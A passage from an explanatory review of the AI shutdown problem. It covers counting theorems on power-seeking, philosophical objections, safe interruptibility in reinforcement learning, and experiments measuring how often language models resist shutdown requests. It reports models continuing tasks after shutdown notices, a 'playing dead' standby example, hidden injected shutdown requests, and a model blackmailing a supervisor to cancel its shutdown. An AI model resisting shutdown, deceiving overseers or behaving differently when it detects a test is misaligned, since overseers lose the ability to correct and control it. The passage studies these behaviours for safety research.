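The theorem assumes nothing about which reward errors are likely, and it also applies to an agent with the correct reward function. To estimate from it how often agents avoid interruption, we would need to know how often they expect to do better by staying on. An agent with an unfinished task usually expects this, unless something in its reward function counts against continuing.

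### Objections to the counting arguments

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in two 2026 papers that these results need much more support before they can show that AI threatens humanity's survival. Several of his objections also apply to the weaker claim at issue here, which concerns ordinary shutdown.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions how much we can learn about a real agent by reordering its reward function. Someone who would help an old lady across the street may value helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a robber, but it doesn't show that this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more reorderings that describe a criminal, without making the person any more dangerous.

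Another objection is that the count depends on how we divide up the states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If there are three rooms and 97 Dreamland states, 97% of reward orders send the agent to Dreamland. Either designers can make agents safe by adding a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would value all the Dreamland states alike, in which case counting states is not a good guide to behaviour.

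*Revisiting the shutdown problem* makes a similar objection to Krakovna and Kramar. A person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't steal an unattended albino snake just because the situation is new. Current models also learn general concepts that carry over to new cases, so a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests may well honour an unfamiliar one. This seems to me the strongest objection to the random-choice assumption, but it means that how often an agent avoids interruption depends on what training taught it about shutdown.

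The same paper points out, against Thornley, that nobody in the theorem has asked the agent to shut down. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request can change an agent's beliefs by warning it that continuing may be harmful, and it can matter in its own right to an agent that cares about people's wishes. This reply assumes that the agent can learn from the request or values complying with it, but the agent with the reversed sign in Carey's game does neither.

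### What defenders can answer

The best reply is the argument in *The Veto Variable* that if a goal takes time to achieve, an early shutdown makes success less likely, whatever the goal is. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and there is a 1% chance at each step that someone stops the agent. The agent finishes only 37% of the time, so an agent that cared only about finishing would gain a lot by removing the chance of being stopped. This calculation doesn't require counting reward functions or assuming a probability distribution over them.

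The same paper concedes that this shows the agent has an incentive but doesn't predict that the agent will act on it, because it doesn't compare the gain with everything else the agent values. The paper also quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who studied agents with randomly selected desires. Gallow found some bias towards choices that leave more choices open later, but concluded that we should not consider the agent more likely than not to promote its own survival.

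Defenders can also argue that training favours some of the reward functions that fit over others. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an agent with a misaligned goal would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The high rewards it earned would then strengthen the misaligned goal. If so, the errors that remain after training are worse than random ones. The argument applies only to agents that understand their own training and have goals that extend beyond it, which excludes the small agents in most of the experiments described earlier.

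### When small errors don't matter

Krakovna and Kramar assume a change so drastic that the agent never sees a familiar state again. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that accepts shutdown still accepts it after a small change in its rewards or surroundings.

Suppose only the rewards change, each by at most e, and every policy within ε of the best under the correct rewards shuts down within N steps on average. By the earlier regret bound, a policy within ε/2 of the best under the wrong rewards is within ε/2 + 2e/(1 − γ) of the best under the correct ones. It therefore still shuts down within N steps on average if e is below ε(1 − γ)/4. With ε = 1, this allows an error of 0.025 per reward when γ = 0.9, but only 0.0025 when γ = 0.99.

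Gunter and colleagues prove a more general theorem in which the transition probabilities can also change. They measure the distance between two environments by comparing the rewards of matching states and where each action leads. If the change is small enough and no other state closely resembles shutdown, every policy within ε/2 of the best reaches a shutdown state within N + 1 steps on average.

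Without that last condition, an arbitrarily small change can undo the result. Suppose a faulty off switch puts the robot into standby, where it does almost nothing but can try to wake up. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, so standby looks nearly the same as being off. But waking up leads to more reward, so under the best policy the robot tries at every step and wakes after about 1,000 steps on average. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead".

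They also warn that the permitted changes may be too small to be useful, and that an agent that eventually shuts down may resist for a while first. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown to every step makes any environment meet their definition, and the average wait for shutdown is then at most a million steps.

A separate theorem for language models doesn't mention rewards. It limits how quickly the probability of shutting down can fall as the model's inputs move away from those used in testing. Neither result measures how large real reward errors are, but together with the counting theorems they suggest that an agent's response to shutdown is most predictable in conditions close to those in which it has been tested.

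### What interruptions teach a learning agent

Reward errors can lead an agent to avoid interruption, but interruptions can also create an error during learning, even when the reward function is right. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong analysed this problem in 2016. According to MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), an agent that expects rewards from what it was doing may learn to avoid interruptions, for example by disabling the interruption button.

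Suppose a robot chooses each evening between dusting a shelf, for a reward of 3, and clearing a mug from the kitchen, for a reward of 4. On half of its kitchen visits, the owner interrupts and sends it to its charger, so it gets 0. Its average reward for a kitchen visit is therefore 2, and a robot that judges the kitchen by this average will keep dusting the shelf. The owner wanted to stop it only on particular evenings, but has taught it to avoid the kitchen.

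Whether the robot makes this mistake depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning computes a move's value from the best action available afterwards, even if the agent did something else. The robot learns from its uninterrupted visits that clearing the mug is worth 4, so it also values going to the kitchen at 4. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the action the agent took next. Half the time that was a trip to the charger, so the robot values going to the kitchen at only 2. Sarsa can be corrected by using the action the robot would have chosen if nobody had interrupted it.

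Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns a policy that would be optimal if the interruptions stopped. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a follow-up on groups of agents, explains that Q-learning has this property only if the agent explores enough. If the owner interrupted every kitchen visit from the start, the robot would never discover what clearing a mug is worth. The model therefore allows interruptions to become more reliable over time and approach certainty, but not to be certain from the start.

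The result also depends on treating an interruption as an override of the robot's action. If the robot's records show only that going to the kitchen leads to the charger half the time, Q-learning treats the interruption as part of the environment and also arrives at 2. Safe interruptibility also doesn't correct errors already in the reward function. A Q-learning robot with a faulty reward of 0.1 for moving the stop button out of reach will learn to move it.

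Developers usually train language models with methods that, like Sarsa, learn from the actions the model took. If an interrupted run scores zero, such a method discourages whatever led to the interruption. How much this matters in practice depends on how developers score interrupted runs.

### Language models told that they would be shut down

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen language models on a list of maths problems. Each model ran a command to fetch each new problem. Partway through, it learned that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

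An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to allow shutdown even if doing so interfered with the task. When told that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others, it resisted 2% of the time.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025) examined the same kind of test by reading the reasoning of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was trying to finish what it took to be its main job. When the prompt said that compliance with shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. Thorstad adds that three leading models also complied once they knew they could let the shutdown happen by asking for the next problem. They also complied when the researchers told them that a more capable system would replace them.

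Thorstad concludes that these results are weak evidence about how models behave in dangerous situations. The maths problems were harmless, all the figures come from one task, and most of the persistent resistance to interruption came from Grok 4.

### Tests on real programming work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) partly address the complaint about relying on one task. They inserted shutdown requests into recorded programming sessions, 50 from each of three collections, and tested seven models. They used six wordings of the request at ten points in each session, which gave 63,000 tests across the seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator.

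Across all models, the rate of non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% on conversations with real developers. In a smaller set of runs, the models had no way to check the request. In another, the researchers hid a shutdown request in a file or query result that the model read during its task, where the right response was to ignore it. The results on Terminal-Bench were:

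| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no check | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

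Fable 5 ignored 23% of the shutdown requests it couldn't check and none of those it could. Much of this may be caution about who is asking rather than resistance to shutdown, because the model also ignored 31 of the 32 hidden requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with nearly all requests, including most of the hidden ones. In the off-switch game, too, an agent has less reason to defer when the signal may not reflect what its user wants.

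### Error, ambiguity or finishing the job

Unclear instructions explain much of the behaviour in the maths test, but not Grok 4's 67%. Adding a single instruction nearly eliminated the behaviour in two of the three most resistant models. A general wish to survive fits the evidence poorly, because models that had information that they were about to be replaced still complied.

An inclination to finish the task fits the results better. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, non-compliance was lowest in all three collections when the model was notified that the requesting team had cancelled the task, which left it nothing to finish. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of a session to 1.2% near the end, and some models explained that they were almost done. Kimi K3 received a warning about its token budget with an instruction to stop immediately, and treated it as a reason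 to hurry. These explanations do not prove motive, and about half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason.

A model may fail to stop because it is trying to finish the task, and a faulty reward may be why it puts finishing first. Training that rewards completed tasks but seldom rewards stopping on request uses a proxy that leaves out something people want. A model trained this way would behave like one that had merely misread its instructions, at least until the instructions were unmistakable. The most informative cases are therefore those in which a model confirmed the signature and still didn't stop. They make up 61% of the non-compliance in the developer conversations, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench, or about 0.9%, 0.2% and 0.4% of all tests. In some of these cases, however, the model agreed to stop but chose the wrong command.

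If training chose at random among the compatible reward functions, and if these tests resembled Krakovna and Kramar's setting, we would expect most models to avoid shutdown most of the time. The models avoided it far less often than that. But the tests used familiar kinds of work, and the theorem is about situations unlike anything in training. The low rates are therefore evidence against applying the theorem to everyday use, but they don't settle whether it applies in unfamiliar situations.

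The tests also measure only what a model does after it receives a request. A model that persuaded its operator not to send one would get a perfect score. Thorstad describes similar behaviour in an earlier experiment, in which Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

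Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other language models rated how much the transcripts looked like an evaluation, giving an average score of 0.98 out of 1 to the Terminal-Bench transcripts and 0.79 to the developer conversations. Every goal in these tests came from the prompt. To find out how models act on a faulty goal acquired in training, Biyani and colleagues suggest running the same tests on models deliberately trained to have one.
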